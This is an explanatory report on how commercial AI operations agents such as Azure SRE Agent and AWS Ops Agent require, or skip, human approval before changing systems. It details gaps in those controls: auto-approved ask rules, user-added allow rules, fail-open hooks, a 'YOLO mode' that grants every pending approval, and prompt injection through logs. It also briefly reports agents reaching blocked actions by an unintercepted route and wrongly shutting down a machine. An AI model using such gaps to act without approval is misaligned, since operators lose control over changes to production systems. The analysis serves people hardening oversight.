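# Approval modes in commercial AI SRE and incident-response agents, 2024 to 2026

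## What does an approval mode in an AI operations agent decide?

An AI operations agent is software that uses a large language model to investigate faults in running computer systems and, in some products, to repair them. Vendors include cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), as well as Datadog, which mainly sells monitoring software, and PagerDuty, which alerts the engineers responsible for a faulty system. Vendors often call the product an "AI SRE", after site reliability engineering, the profession of keeping online services running.

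An approval mode is the setting that determines whether the agent must ask a person before it takes an action. An agent that acts without asking can restart the wrong server and take down a website that was only slow, but waiting for approval from a sleeping engineer leaves the site slow until someone wakes up.

### From alert to fix

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, the agent for its Azure cloud, gives the example of a web application that responds slowly because it has nearly run out of memory.

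Monitoring software records an application's response times, memory use and error counts, and pages the on-call engineer when one of them crosses a threshold. Without an agent, the engineer reads graphs and logs, looks for recent changes and settles on a probable cause. The engineer then tries to get the application working again, for example by restarting it or returning to the previous version, and watches the graphs to see whether the fix helped. Somebody still has to find out why the problem occurred, such as why memory filled up, and that may mean changing the program's code days later. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* divides this process into detection, investigation, recovery and prevention.

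The agent usually starts work when an alert fires, before anyone has looked at it. Datadog's agent, as Tai describes it in *Introducing Bits Investigation, your AI on-call teammate*, first reads the alert message, earlier investigations of the same alert and any linked runbooks (prepared procedures, written or scripted, for known kinds of fault). It then forms several hypotheses about the cause, queries the monitoring data to test them, and labels each one validated, invalidated or inconclusive. It posts its findings to the team's Slack channel, often before the engineer has got to a computer.

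Up to this point the agent has taken only read actions, which inspect a system without changing it. Restarts, capacity increases and release rollbacks are write actions, because they change the system. Approval modes deal mainly with write actions, since a bad restart can cut off customers, while a bad query wastes a little time. Sending a Slack message or opening a ticket also changes something, and vendors differ on whether these actions need a person's approval. Azure SRE Agent, for example, sends messages without showing an approval button.

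In Microsoft's example, the agent reports high memory use and proposes to restart the application. It warns of 30 to 60 seconds of possible downtime and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny. The person entitled to press them is the approver. A careful approver might open the memory graph and check whether a release went out an hour earlier, while a hurried one might read only the one-line diagnosis before clicking. Review depth is how much of the evidence an approver examines before deciding, and approval rate is the share of proposals that approvers accept. A high approval rate doesn't show how deep the reviews are, because a team that approves everything may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading the evidence.

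The last step is to check the result. AWS states on its product page that its agent confirms after each action that the issue is resolved. For the slow application, such a check would show that the restart had brought memory back to normal, but not what had caused the problem.

### Permission, approval mode and runbook scoping

Two other controls, permissions and runbook scoping, can stop the same restart, and people often confuse them with the approval mode. Permissions determine what the agent's credentials allow it to reach or change, whether or not it must ask first. Microsoft separates permissions from what it calls run modes, which determine whether the agent should ask, and the agent must satisfy both before it acts. Runbook scoping limits the agent to procedures that people have written or approved beforehand.

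Suppose the restart would in fact cure the slow application, and vary one control at a time.

- **Permission.** The agent's account may read the application's settings and logs but may not change anything. The cloud platform rejects the restart command, even if the agent is free to act without asking. AWS recommended this arrangement in its guide to limiting the agent's access, which advised customers to grant read-only permissions and to avoid any that let the agent modify or delete resources.
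- **Approval mode.** The account may restart the application, but the agent is in Review mode, in which it proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or deny it. The approver presses Deny, or sleeps through the message. Nothing restarts. In Autonomous mode, where the agent acts without waiting and reports afterwards, the restart would already have happened.
- **Runbook scoping.** The account may restart the application and the agent need not ask, but the team has confined it to a short list of procedures, such as adding a second copy of the application or saving a snapshot of its memory. No procedure on the list restarts anything, so the agent cannot either.

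An early AWS assistant combined scoping, through a library of prepared procedures, with approval by an engineer. AWS's *Investigate and remediate operational issues with Amazon Q Developer (in preview)* walks through an example in which an alarm leads to the hypothesis that a database table is refusing requests because they exceed its reserved capacity. The assistant suggests matching runbooks from a library of over 400 written by AWS and thousands written by customers. The engineer opens one, checks whether it has run successfully in this account before, enters the parameters, reads a preview of the effect on the targeted resources, and selects Execute.

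A runbook can also serve as guidance, which is a weaker control. Jain (2025), in *Enterprise-Ready and Extensible*, a Microsoft post about the preview of Azure SRE Agent, describes runbook instructions that customers supply and the agent follows. Instructions make a language model more likely to take the preferred steps, but it can still take others. A team that needs a firm limit has to set it through permissions or a tool that can run only the listed procedures.

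The controls also affect one another. When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, it asks a user to lend it temporary access, which adds another request for consent. According to the AWS guide quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, the customer creates a role with elevated rights that limits what the agent can change. Each approval produces credentials for only the approved operation on the approved resources, so the agent never holds all of the role's rights at once. This design limits the effect of a careless approval to that operation on those resources. If an agent has broad standing rights, approval may be the only safeguard that keeps a mistaken proposal from affecting the whole system.

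### The range of modes

Vendors use different names for their settings, but the behaviour falls along a scale. The table follows the slow application through it.

| Mode | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reports that memory is nearly full, and since when | Works out a fix and carries it out |
| Recommend | Adds that a restart should help, and how to do it | Decides, then performs the restart |
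| Propose and wait (Review mode) | Prepares the restart and holds it | Approves or denies; the agent does the rest |
| Act within rules | Restarts if a rule allows it for this application; otherwise asks or stops | Writes the rules in advance and handles the exceptions |
| Act and report (Autonomous mode) | Restarts at once and reports the result | Reads the report |

The rules in the fourth row are guardrails. Each one applies to a whole class of actions, such as every deletion or every change to a production database, and blocks those actions, allows them or sends them to a person. Guardrails can be added to any mode that lets the agent make changes. A single product can also offer modes across much of the scale. Microsoft advertises a range from recommended actions to automated responses within guardrails, and a customer may well choose one setting for test systems and a stricter one for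 systems that serve the public.

The step from "recommend" to "propose and wait" probably matters most for how closely engineers review an action. An engineer who has to perform a restart must open the console, find the right application and use their own credentials, and will likely see some of the application's state along the way. If they only have to approve the restart, they can press a button on their phone without looking at the evidence.

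When an announcement calls an agent "autonomous", the word may cover only read actions and sorting. Tai writes that Datadog's agent "works completely autonomously", meaning that it starts investigating without a prompt. AWS (2026) likewise describes an agent that "autonomously triages incidents" and then guides teams to a resolution. A buyer can't tell from either description whether the agent may restart anything.

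Approval can also take place outside the agent. When the cause lies in the program's code, several agents write a fix and open a pull request, which lets colleagues review the change before it joins the main version. This adds a proposal to the code repository, but the running application doesn't change until somebody merges the pull request and the team releases the new code. A pull request is therefore a form of propose and wait, in which the approver is whoever has the right to merge and the evidence is the changed lines and the automated test results. Datadog's (2025) code-fixing agent works this way, with users reviewing and merging the changes. However, the protection depends on the repository's settings. Jain mentions coding agents that create pull requests automatically and "merge changes after validation", but doesn't specify whether a person does the validating.

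### From assistants to agents that act, 2024 to 2026

The first products summarised incidents and investigated alerts. On 26 June, Datadog's *DASH 2024* (2024) announced a private beta in which the company's assistant, Bits AI, investigated alerts without constant prompting. On 30 July, PagerDuty (2024) presented PagerDuty Advance, which summarised incidents in Slack, suggested troubleshooting steps and drafted status updates. On 3 December, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer adds operational investigation capability (Preview)* (2024) introduced the assistant with the runbook library. It was renamed CloudWatch investigations when it left preview in June 2025 (AWS, *Now in GA*, 2025).

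In 2025, vendors released previews of their agents, which customers could try before general availability, when a vendor opens a finished product to everyone. Azure SRE Agent was the first from a large cloud provider, on 19 May. From the start, it could restart applications, add capacity and roll back releases "with approval of the user" (dchelupati, 2025, *Introducing Azure SRE Agent*). By 1 September, customers could give it read-only access and have it request explicit approval for any write operation. A month later, Jain (2025) announced in *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* that anyone could use the preview without signing up.

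Datadog put its on-call agent, then called Bits AI SRE, into limited availability on 10 June 2025. IT Brief UK's *Datadog launches Bits AI SRE Agent to speed up IT incident fixes* (2025) reported the full launch on 5 December. PagerDuty offered an SRE Agent in early access in its autumn release and projected general availability for the last quarter of the year. That agent could suggest remedies and run them once approved, according to ADMIN Magazine's *PagerDuty Launches End-to-End AI Agent Suite*. AWS (2025) announced the preview of AWS DevOps Agent on 2 December. During an incident, this agent only made recommendations, in what AWS called mitigation plans, with detailed specifications for developers or their coding tools to carry out.

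Microsoft's and AWS's agents both reached general availability in March 2026. Microsoft announced its release on 10 March in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026). AWS announced its release on 31 March, although its *Document history* dates it 30 March.

The AWS agent reached general availability without write actions. On 23 June, AWS created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which grants elevated rights for changes an operator has approved. AWS's *What's new* lists these changes, which AWS calls directed actions, under 25 August. Read-only actions are on by default, and actions that create or modify a resource are off. In November, AWS documented an expanded set of directed actions in outside services, including GitHub and PagerDuty. On 2 December, it added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, in documentation that now calls the product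 AWS Ops Agent.

Its competitors were moving the same way. In June, Datadog's technology chief, Alexis Lê-Quôc, said Bits AI had so far "focused on investigating the root cause of issues" and called it capable of "truly autonomous operations" (APMdigest, *Datadog Launches 100+ Capabilities*). PagerDuty planned to offer early access to a "fully autonomous responder" in the second half of 2026 (APMdigest, *PagerDuty Announces Spring 2026 Release*).

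### The kind of evidence available

Product documentation is plentiful and shows quite precisely what happens when someone presses Approve. Microsoft tabulates how its agent behaves under different combinations of permission and mode, and AWS's change record for its agent has more than a hundred dated entries since March 2026. These documents don't report how often people press Approve or what they look at before they do.

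Accounts of use come mostly from the vendors and from customers the vendors chose to present. In March 2026 Microsoft counted more than 35,000 incidents that the agent had mitigated inside the company. By August it was reporting over 1.5 million incidents processed, with "up to 50% resolved autonomously without human intervention" (Microsoft, 2026). Comparing the two totals reveals little about growth because one counts incidents mitigated and the other counts incidents processed. The 50% is a best case, not an average, and a resolved incident might have been one that needed a restart or a false alarm that the agent closed. AWS cites preview customers who report up to 75% less time to resolution, which is also a best case, and does not mention approvals alongside the figure.

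Some of the numbers are also less directly observed than they appear. In 2024, PagerDuty claimed that its status-update feature saves at least 75 hours a month. It had interviewed just over 20 early customers, who reported savings of up to 15 minutes per responder per incident, and it multiplied that upper figure by five responders and 60 incidents. The result is a maximum for that workload, but PagerDuty presented it as a minimum.

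Better data may already exist in customers' records. AWS says that its audit log, CloudTrail, links every approval and action to the operator who approved it. Calculating an approval rate also requires the number of denials, which AWS does not mention.

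## When does Azure SRE Agent ask before acting?

In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent asks a person before it changes anything in Azure, while in Autonomous mode it usually acts without asking. The mode depends on what started the work, such as a chat message, an incident or a schedule. Customers can make exceptions for individual commands, and an agent that lacks a permission has to ask for it in either mode.

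### What Review mode covers

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, Review mode applies to Azure infrastructure operations. These are Azure command-line instructions, requests to Azure Resource Manager (the service that creates and changes Azure resources) and commands to Kubernetes, a system for running applications. Read-only commands, such as those that list virtual machines, run without approval in both modes.

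Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives a fuller example of a restart proposal, including the evidence the approver sees. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% since 1:30, that nobody has released new code recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It posts these findings and recommends a restart. The agent chose all of this evidence, so an approver who suspects another cause, such as a surge in traffic, has to open the graphs.

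A restart that needs approval can't happen until someone gives it, so Microsoft's claim that the agent handles everything "while you sleep" isn't true of those restarts. The wait can be a large part of an outage even when someone is at their desk. In Microsoft's demonstration of a database connection fault, approval came about 16 minutes after the alert and six minutes after the agent had found the cause.

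Review mode doesn't apply when the agent sends emails, posts to Teams or queries outside data sources. The agent does these things based on its own reasoning and the customer's instructions. A mistaken email could lead the whole company to believe an outage is over when it isn't.

Whether an action counts as a read or a write also depends on which tool the agent uses, so the classification doesn't always match the action's effect. One post on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog page describes a cost report that retrieves spending data through a tool called RunAzCliWriteCommands, because the request uses a web method (POST) that often carries changes. The query changes nothing, but an agent in Review mode would presumably still ask for approval. A team tired of approving it might exempt the whole tool, which would also exempt restarts.

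The agent refuses some commands in every mode. It never runs Azure delete or remove commands, and tells users to delete resources themselves in the Azure portal. It also refuses all commands to Key Vault, where Azure customers keep passwords and encryption keys, and won't modify a resource locked as read-only. *Execute Mitigations* mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that should only monitor, although *Run Modes* lists only Review and Autonomous.

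In November 2026, Microsoft extended the agent to AWS and Google Cloud in a public preview, with the same run modes and tool rules. Approval settings for AWS tools apply to all of a customer's AWS connections, so a customer apparently can't require approval in a production account and waive it in a test account. A smaller version of the agent, built into the portal for Azure Container Apps, asks before it reads anything and can't change resources.

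### The defaults

A new agent's global mode is Review unless the person creating the agent chooses otherwise. Most unattended work, however, starts from an incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a certain class of incidents, or from a scheduled task, such as a daily health check. Each plan and task has its own mode, which is Autonomous by default. The global mode applies only where nobody has set a mode for the plan or task.

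The agent's settings page will therefore show "Review" even if all the agent's response plans are Autonomous. The form for creating a plan does show the choice, with one option labeled "Autonomous (Default)". But that default conflicts with Microsoft's own advice. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching any plan to Autonomous. Its tutorial also recommends starting with Review.

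Connecting an incident platform such as PagerDuty automatically creates another plan, called the quickstart plan. Microsoft warns that it runs alongside the customer's own plans, so the agent may process an incident twice, and advises deleting it. If the quickstart plan has the usual default, Autonomous mode, the agent could also handle incidents in that mode that the customer had assigned to Review.

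Other software can start the agent too. Microsoft's *HTTP Triggers* describes web addresses that a monitoring tool or release pipeline can call when something fails. Each trigger has its own autonomy level. The calling account needs only the Standard User role, which can't approve actions. Any data sent with the call becomes part of the agent's instructions. If the trigger is Autonomous, a failed release can lead the agent to change production without involving anyone who can approve the change.

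These defaults seem to conflict with what Microsoft has told customers. In October 2025, Jain wrote that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval". Under the current documentation, this is true only in some configurations. If a customer gives the agent write access, connects PagerDuty and saves a response plan without changing the autonomy level, the agent will restart a server without asking. If the customer leaves the agent with read access, which Microsoft describes as the default, the agent has to ask for someone's credentials first, and Jain's statement holds. The documentation pages are undated, so the defaults may also have changed since October 2025.

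A newer Microsoft post, from August 2026, has the same problem. It argues against requiring approval for everything, and describes the company's "current production boundary" as one where "every mutation requires human approval". This may be how Microsoft runs the agent on its own services, but it isn't how a response plan works with default settings, so customers need to check each plan's autonomy level.

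### Who can approve

Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* divides the relevant powers among four roles as follows:

| Role | Ask the agent for a fix | Create response plans | Create scheduled tasks | Approve actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | No | No | No |
| Standard User | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Author | No | Yes | No | No |
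| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a Microsoft example that predates the Author role, a junior engineer with the Standard User role asks why an application can't connect to its storage, and the agent finds an invalid connection setting. When the engineer tells it to fix the problem, the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application. The engineer can't approve the plan, so it goes to an Administrator. The agent then makes the change with its own credentials.

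This separates the person who wants the change from the person who approves it, a common safeguard in banks and other regulated businesses. Microsoft suggests the Standard User role for first responders and the Administrator role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. At night, however, a team that follows this advice may page an engineer who can read the proposal but has to wake somebody else to approve it.

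People who already control the agent's Azure resource can easily become Administrators. Whoever creates the agent gets the role automatically. If someone has general Owner or Contributor rights over the resource but no role in the agent, the portal offers to make them an Administrator when they open it.

Authors can't approve actions such as restarts, but they can create and edit response plans, and creating a plan includes choosing its autonomy level. An Author can therefore apparently remove the approval step for a whole class of incidents. Microsoft prevents Standard Users from doing something similar through the agent's programming interface, where they can't create a scheduled task with a more permissive mode than the global one. That limit applies only when the task is created, and *Run Modes* describes no equivalent for Authors and response plans.

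### When the agent lacks a permission

Each agent has its own account in Azure, called a managed identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the customer chooses one of two permission levels when creating the agent. At the Reader level, the agent can view resources and query logs and metrics. At the Privileged level, it can also modify the kinds of resource the customer has assigned to it. Even a Reader-level agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings across the subscription, the unit that holds a customer's Azure resources.

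The agent first tries each command with its own identity. If Azure rejects the command, the agent asks to rerun it with a person's credentials, which is called on-behalf-of access. The button then reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". Only Administrators using a work or school account can press it.

This request also appears in Autonomous mode, even for a read-only command. For write actions, Microsoft's table lists only two of the four combinations of permission and mode, but the other two follow from its definitions.

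| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has permission | Asks for approval | Acts, then reports |
| The agent lacks permission | Asks for an Administrator's credentials | Asks for an Administrator's credentials |

A cautious customer can keep the agent at the Reader level. The agent must then request credentials to change applications or servers, which guarantees that a person takes part, whatever mode an Author has chosen for the response plan.

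Granting access is a bigger decision than approving an action, because the agent then acts with the Administrator's rights, which may be much broader than its own. The request names a scope, but Microsoft's example is management.azure.com, the address of Azure's entire management interface, so the Administrator can learn almost nothing from it about which resources the agent could reach.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about how long the access lasts. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* states that the agent doesn't retain the user's permissions and returns to its own identity after the operation. *Agent Permissions* describes an encrypted access token that stays on the approval record. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses that token for every operation within the task, but not for other tasks. An Administrator who intends to lend their credentials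 for one restart may therefore authorize several commands.

### Rules for individual tools

Run modes are broad, and a team may want finer control, such as letting the agent restart applications freely but never touch the database, or having it ask before it posts in a company-wide channel. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes guardrails for this. Each rule has a pattern and one of three instructions: allow, ask or deny. The pattern matches the name of a tool, which is a function the agent can call. For tools that run commands, it can also match the text of the command. An asterisk matches any text, so one rule can cover every command that begins with the same words.

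Rules exist at three levels.

| Scope | Who can add rules | Permitted rules | Where the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Administrators | Allow, ask, deny | The whole agent |
| Custom agent | Administrators and authors | Allow | One specialised agent that the customer has built |
| Thread | Any user | Allow | One conversation |

When the agent calls a tool, the system checks for a matching deny rule, then an allow rule at any level, then an ask rule, and applies the first match. A global deny therefore overrides any allow rule that a user adds.

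These rules are one of four controls, which the system applies in this order:

1. **Hooks** are checks that Administrators write, either as scripts or as instructions to a language model. A hook can allow the call, block it, demand a person's approval or leave the decision to the other controls.
2. **Tool access policies** apply if no hook has decided.
3. **Default approval** applies if no policy matches. Some tools carry a marker that they need approval, and customers can add the same requirement to tools that reach outside services.
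4. **The run mode** determines what happens to a request for approval. In Review mode the agent waits for a person. In Autonomous mode the system approves the request itself.

Because the run mode comes last, an ask rule doesn't make the agent ask in Autonomous mode. Microsoft's table of outcomes lists the result as "Auto-approved". An ask rule for a dangerous command therefore adds no protection in this mode, though its name could easily lead an Administrator to expect an exception.

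An allow rule also overrides an ask rule, "even in Review mode". This may surprise someone used to access systems where the more specific or more cautious rule takes precedence. If an Administrator writes a global ask rule for a command and the creator of a custom agent allows the same command, the custom agent runs it without asking.

Thread-scoped rules also let almost any user skip approvals. Microsoft presents them as a way for an on-call engineer to skip approval for a tool they have already validated, and lists "any user" as able to add one. A Reader presumably can't, since that role can't modify anything, but a Standard User apparently can, even though they aren't entitled to give the approval they would be waiving. The rule lasts for one conversation and can't override a deny rule, but the documentation sets no limit on how broad it may be within that conversation, and a single asterisk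 matches all tools.

This undoes the separation between the junior engineer and the Administrator in the earlier example. The engineer could ask for the fix, add an allow rule and have the agent apply the fix with its own, wider permissions. Microsoft wrote in its August 2026 post that the agent must never widen a user's authority. Thread-level rules violate that principle unless the service makes a further check that Microsoft hasn't documented.

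### Requiring a person in Autonomous mode

An Administrator can still make the agent wait for a person by writing a hook. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes the PreToolUse hook, which runs before the agent uses a tool. If the hook returns "ask", the agent waits for a person's approval in either mode, and no allow rule can prevent this because hooks run first. Apart from withholding permissions, this is the only documented way to keep a person involved in one kind of command while the rest of a response plan runs in Autonomous mode.

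Customers can create a PreToolUse hook only through the API or a configuration file, not in the portal. A hook that asks for approval has to be a script, because one that relies on a language model can only pass or reject a call. If a language-model hook returns "ask", the call goes through. A PreToolUse hook that doesn't specify which tools it applies to never runs.

If a hook's script crashes or takes too long, the agent proceeds with the action by default. Microsoft warns that "a hook crash silently removes the guardrail" and advises customers to change this setting for any hook that matters to security. The main agent can also hand parts of a job to child agents, which can't stop to ask a user, so requiring approval for a child's command blocks it. A hook attached to the main agent doesn't cover its children's commands, so the Administrator has to create the hook for all agents or attach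 it to the child.

Hooks can remove protection as well as add it. They run before deny rules, and a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny rule. Only Administrators can create hooks, and the system logs each override. Microsoft runs its own safety hooks before the customer's, and customers can't disable them.

Microsoft's first public example of a safety hook would not have worked as described. *Agent Hooks* (Suri, March 2026) presented a script meant to let the agent restart a PostgreSQL database while blocking every operation the team hadn't approved. The script is a PostToolUse hook, which runs after the tool has finished. According to Microsoft's current documentation, such a hook can't stop a command from deleting anything. It can only withhold the result from the agent.

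The script also blocks less than the post suggests. It allows the restart, blocks seven patterns such as deleting a database table, and then allows everything else. Suri says the hook would block changes to firewall rules, but they match none of the seven patterns. Anyone who copied the example in March should replace it with a PreToolUse hook or a deny rule.

### A sample policy, command by command

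*Tool Access Policies* includes a short global policy that shows how the rules combine. The policy lets the agent run "kubectl get", which uses kubectl, the command-line program for Kubernetes, to list what is running. The agent must ask before running "kubectl apply", which changes the system to match a configuration file, and it cannot run "kubectl delete", which removes something. The policy also allows Azure commands that read and denies Azure commands that delete.

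The table applies when the agent has write permission and the customer has written no hooks. The last column adds Microsoft's sample thread-level rule, which allows "kubectl apply -f deploy.yaml", a command that applies one particular file.

| Command | Review mode | Autonomous mode | Review mode with the thread-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| kubectl get pods | Runs at once | Runs at once | Runs at once |
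| kubectl apply -f deploy.yaml | Waits for an Administrator | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| kubectl apply -f other.yaml | Waits for an Administrator | Runs at once | Waits for an Administrator |
| kubectl delete pod web-1 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The allow rule matches `get`, so the agent runs the command. The agent would run it without the rule too, because reading needs no approval.

No deny or allow rule matches the `apply` command, so the system uses the ask rule. In Review mode the agent shows the approval buttons and waits, while in Autonomous mode the system approves the command itself. Deleting the ask rule would change neither result, because Review mode already requires approval for Kubernetes changes and Autonomous mode already allows them. Ask rules are useful only in Review mode, for tools that would otherwise run without approval, such as the one that posts to Teams.

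The deny rule blocks deletions in every mode because it matches first. Adding a thread-level rule to allow a deletion has no effect.

After someone adds the thread-level allow rule for apply, the system reaches it before the ask rule, and the agent applies the file without asking. An Administrator might not learn of it until afterwards. The rule matches only the text of the command, which doesn't include the contents of deploy.yaml. If the file changes later in the conversation, the same rule lets the agent apply the new version, even if nobody has read it. Microsoft's sample for custom agents is broader, allowing every apply command and every "kubectl rollout" command, including those that restart an application or return it to an earlier version.

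The sample's deny rules may also miss some Kubernetes deletions. The rule against Azure deletions uses the name "bash", which Microsoft defines as covering all the tools that run Azure, Kubernetes or shell commands. The rule against Kubernetes deletions names only RunKubectlWriteCommand, so under Microsoft's matching rules it wouldn't match a "kubectl delete" sent through the agent's separate terminal or shell tools. Writing the rule as "bash(kubectl delete *)" should cover all of these tools.

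Microsoft's August 2026 post reports that the company had recently closed a gap that let the agent take a blocked action by another route. The post also mentions an agent that wrongly shut down a virtual machine through a path the approval policy didn't intercept.

### What the audit record keeps

The agent logs its work to Application Insights, an Azure monitoring service, in the customer's account. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine kinds of event, including every tool call and Azure command. The ApprovalDecision event records each time a user approves or rejects a proposed action.

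Microsoft gives little detail about how Azure SRE Agent records who approved an action. For tool calls, incidents and calls to the language model, it lists the fields in each record with example values. For approval decisions, it gives only a query that retrieves them. *User Roles and Permissions* says the audit record shows who approved an action, so the record probably includes the approver's name. But the fields that *Execute Mitigations* lists for each fix include the agent's identity, the action, the time, the trigger and the result, with no field for the approver. When an Administrator lets the agent use their credentials, the result message in the conversation names that Administrator.

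Customers can work out their own approval rate because the log includes rejections, but the rate would leave out proposals that nobody answered. It would also leave out commands that a thread-level rule allows, since those never reach an approver. If a team exempts its routine commands, its approval rate will cover only the unusual ones, and could fall even if the agent's proposals were getting better.

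An approval in the log may not mean that a person reviewed the action. Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, which lets AI assistants manage Azure, includes a "YOLO mode" tool that starts an investigation and automatically grants every pending approval. The tool records these approvals for auditing, but a customer would have to find out how to tell them apart from approvals given by people. Microsoft doesn't specify which role the tool requires, but presumably the caller must be an Administrator.

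The log can also roughly indicate how thoroughly approvers review the agent's requests. Every event has a timestamp and a conversation number, so a customer could measure the time between the agent's message and the decision. Someone who approves a restart after four seconds hasn't opened the memory graph. A 20-minute gap is harder to interpret, because the approver may have been studying the evidence or may not have seen the message yet.

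## What must happen before the AWS and Google Cloud agents change anything?

Before AWS Ops Agent changes anything in a customer's AWS account, the customer must turn on write actions, set up a role for those actions in that account and approve the specific change. According to the agent's settings page, "Every change needs your approval", so the agent has no equivalent of Azure's Autonomous mode for these changes. When Google previewed the investigation feature of its Google Cloud assistant in 2025, the assistant could recommend fixes but not make them.

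### From written plans to approved changes

At first, AWS's agent only wrote mitigation plans for people to carry out. By general availability in March 2026, it could suggest code fixes in those plans but still couldn't apply them. In a post about pairing the agent with Kiro CLI, a command-line coding agent, AWS said its own agent handled "the first half" of an automated repair, meaning the investigation and the plan. Kiro supplied the fix. Customers who use this setup depend on Kiro's own permissions and prompts to control changes, because an approval step in one agent doesn't restrict the other.

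As late as June, AWS's security guide described the lack of write tools as a safeguard. The agent could open tickets and support cases, but it had no tool that could change a resource. An attacker therefore couldn't alter the infrastructure through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a log.

On 27 July, AWS began showing mitigation proposals inside the investigation view, where an operator could refine each one "before applying it". AWS described investigation and mitigation as a single automated flow, but the agent could not take write actions until a month later, so the operator presumably had to make the change.

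AWS then added directed actions, which it defines as operations that someone explicitly asks the agent to perform, on 25 August. It published instructions for running a whole mitigation plan this way on 2 December, the same week it launched AWS Greenlight. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presented Greenlight as a move toward agents that act alone.

### Turning on write actions

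In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) describes setting up the feature three days after its release. Takayama, an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, first registered an action role for the account. An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. He then switched on agent actions in the agent's settings.

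The switch affects only accounts that have an action role, so a customer can let the agent repair a test account while production stays read-only. Microsoft's approval settings for AWS tools apparently don't allow this.

The agent's console can create the role with AWS's ready-made permissions, AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy. These allow every operation on every resource, except in nine services that handle identities, accounts, organizations and resource sharing. In those nine, they allow only eight harmless operations, such as listing roles. Takayama was struck by the contrast with the agent's read permissions, which AWS had widened step by step. A customer who wants a narrower role has to write the permissions by hand.

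Teams that wrote the role by hand could also make a mistake in its trust policy, which specifies who may take on the role. Directed actions need three particular entries there. If one was missing, the action failed when the agent tried to get its credentials, which could be in the middle of an outage, after an operator had approved the fix. On 14 October, AWS published a template that creates the role with the right entries. Teams that built a role before then should test it with a harmless change before they need an urgent one.

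### How the agent carries out one change

Suppose someone has deleted a network route, a table entry that tells traffic where to go, so an application can no longer reach the internet. After the agent has found the cause and written a plan to restore the route, the repair goes as follows.

1. The operator asks the agent in chat to carry out the plan.
2. The agent prepares the operation, called CreateRoute, and pauses to request approval.
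3. The operator approves or rejects it.
4. If the operator approves, the agent takes on the action role and attaches a session policy, a temporary list of permissions. This one covers only CreateRoute and only the resources that the operator approved.
5. AWS issues temporary credentials with those limits, and the agent uses them to add the route.

AWS lets the agent perform an operation only if both the role and the session policy allow it.

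With AWS's ready-made role, R includes restarting servers, resizing databases and changing thousands of other settings. S contains only one operation on one route table, so the overlap contains only that operation too. If the language model also requests a server restart, AWS rejects the request because the restart is in R but not in S.

The overlap can also be empty. If the customer wrote a role that covers only databases, CreateRoute is in S but not in R, so the repair fails even though the operator approved it. This is why Takayama calls the role a ceiling.

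AWS also maintains a list of supported operations, and the agent must build every session policy from that list. S can therefore never include an operation that isn't on the list. The table shows how the limits combine.

| Proposed operation | Does the role allow it? | Is it on AWS's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a route, ready-made role | Yes | Yes | Runs once approved |
| Add a route, role limited to databases | No | Yes | Fails despite approval |
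| Add a firewall rule, ready-made role | Yes | No | The agent can't run it |

This is much more restrictive than Azure SRE Agent's on-behalf-of access, in which an Administrator lends the agent rights that may extend far beyond the task. It also limits the damage from prompt injection. An attacker's text might cause the agent to propose a change, but approval for one operation doesn't give the agent credentials for another.

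But narrow credentials don't make the approved operation correct. A route to the wrong gateway uses the same operation on the same table as a route to the right one, so a session policy that limits only the operation and the resource would allow both. Only the approver can catch that mistake, by comparing the proposed gateway with the one the network is supposed to use.

### What approval can't unlock

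The agent refuses three kinds of operation even when the role allows them and the operator approves:

- **Deleting resources.** AWS's examples are servers, storage buckets, database tables, functions and stacks (groups of resources that a customer manages together). AWS wants people to do this with their own credentials.
- **Changing permissions boundaries.** A boundary is a cap on what a role can do, whatever its other permissions. Since boundaries can constrain the agent, AWS doesn't let the agent change them.
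- **Passing a role to a service.** A new server or function often needs a role of its own. If the agent could choose that role, it might create a function with wider permissions than it has itself and act through the function.

According to the AWS guide that Takayama summarizes, the agent explains why it is refusing and, where possible, how to do the job manually.

Two of these refusals are redundant with AWS's ready-made role, because changing a boundary and passing a role are both operations in AWS's identity service, which the role excludes. They matter more for customers who write their own role and grant too many permissions. The ban on deletion matters for everyone, because even the ready-made role allows the agent to delete a database table.

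The restriction on passing roles prevents the agent from making some ordinary repairs. For example, if a server fails and the standard fix is to launch a replacement with the same role attached, a person has to launch it.

A change can also do as much harm as a deletion without deleting any resources. For example, reducing the number of running copies of an application to zero takes it offline. If AWS's list includes that operation, an approver in a hurry can allow it.

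### Two faults in a demonstration network

Takayama tested the process on a sample network that AWS publishes for practicing incident response. He created two faults, let the agent investigate each, and then asked it in chat to carry out the resulting plan.

For the first fault, Takayama deleted a rule from a database's security group, the firewall that determines which machines may connect to it, and the application lost its connection. The agent investigated and produced a mitigation plan that would restore the rule with the `authorize_security_group_ingress` operation. When Takayama told it to proceed, it couldn't, because AWS didn't support that operation as a directed action. The role allowed the operation, but he checked the session policy in the AWS console and found that it wasn't included there.

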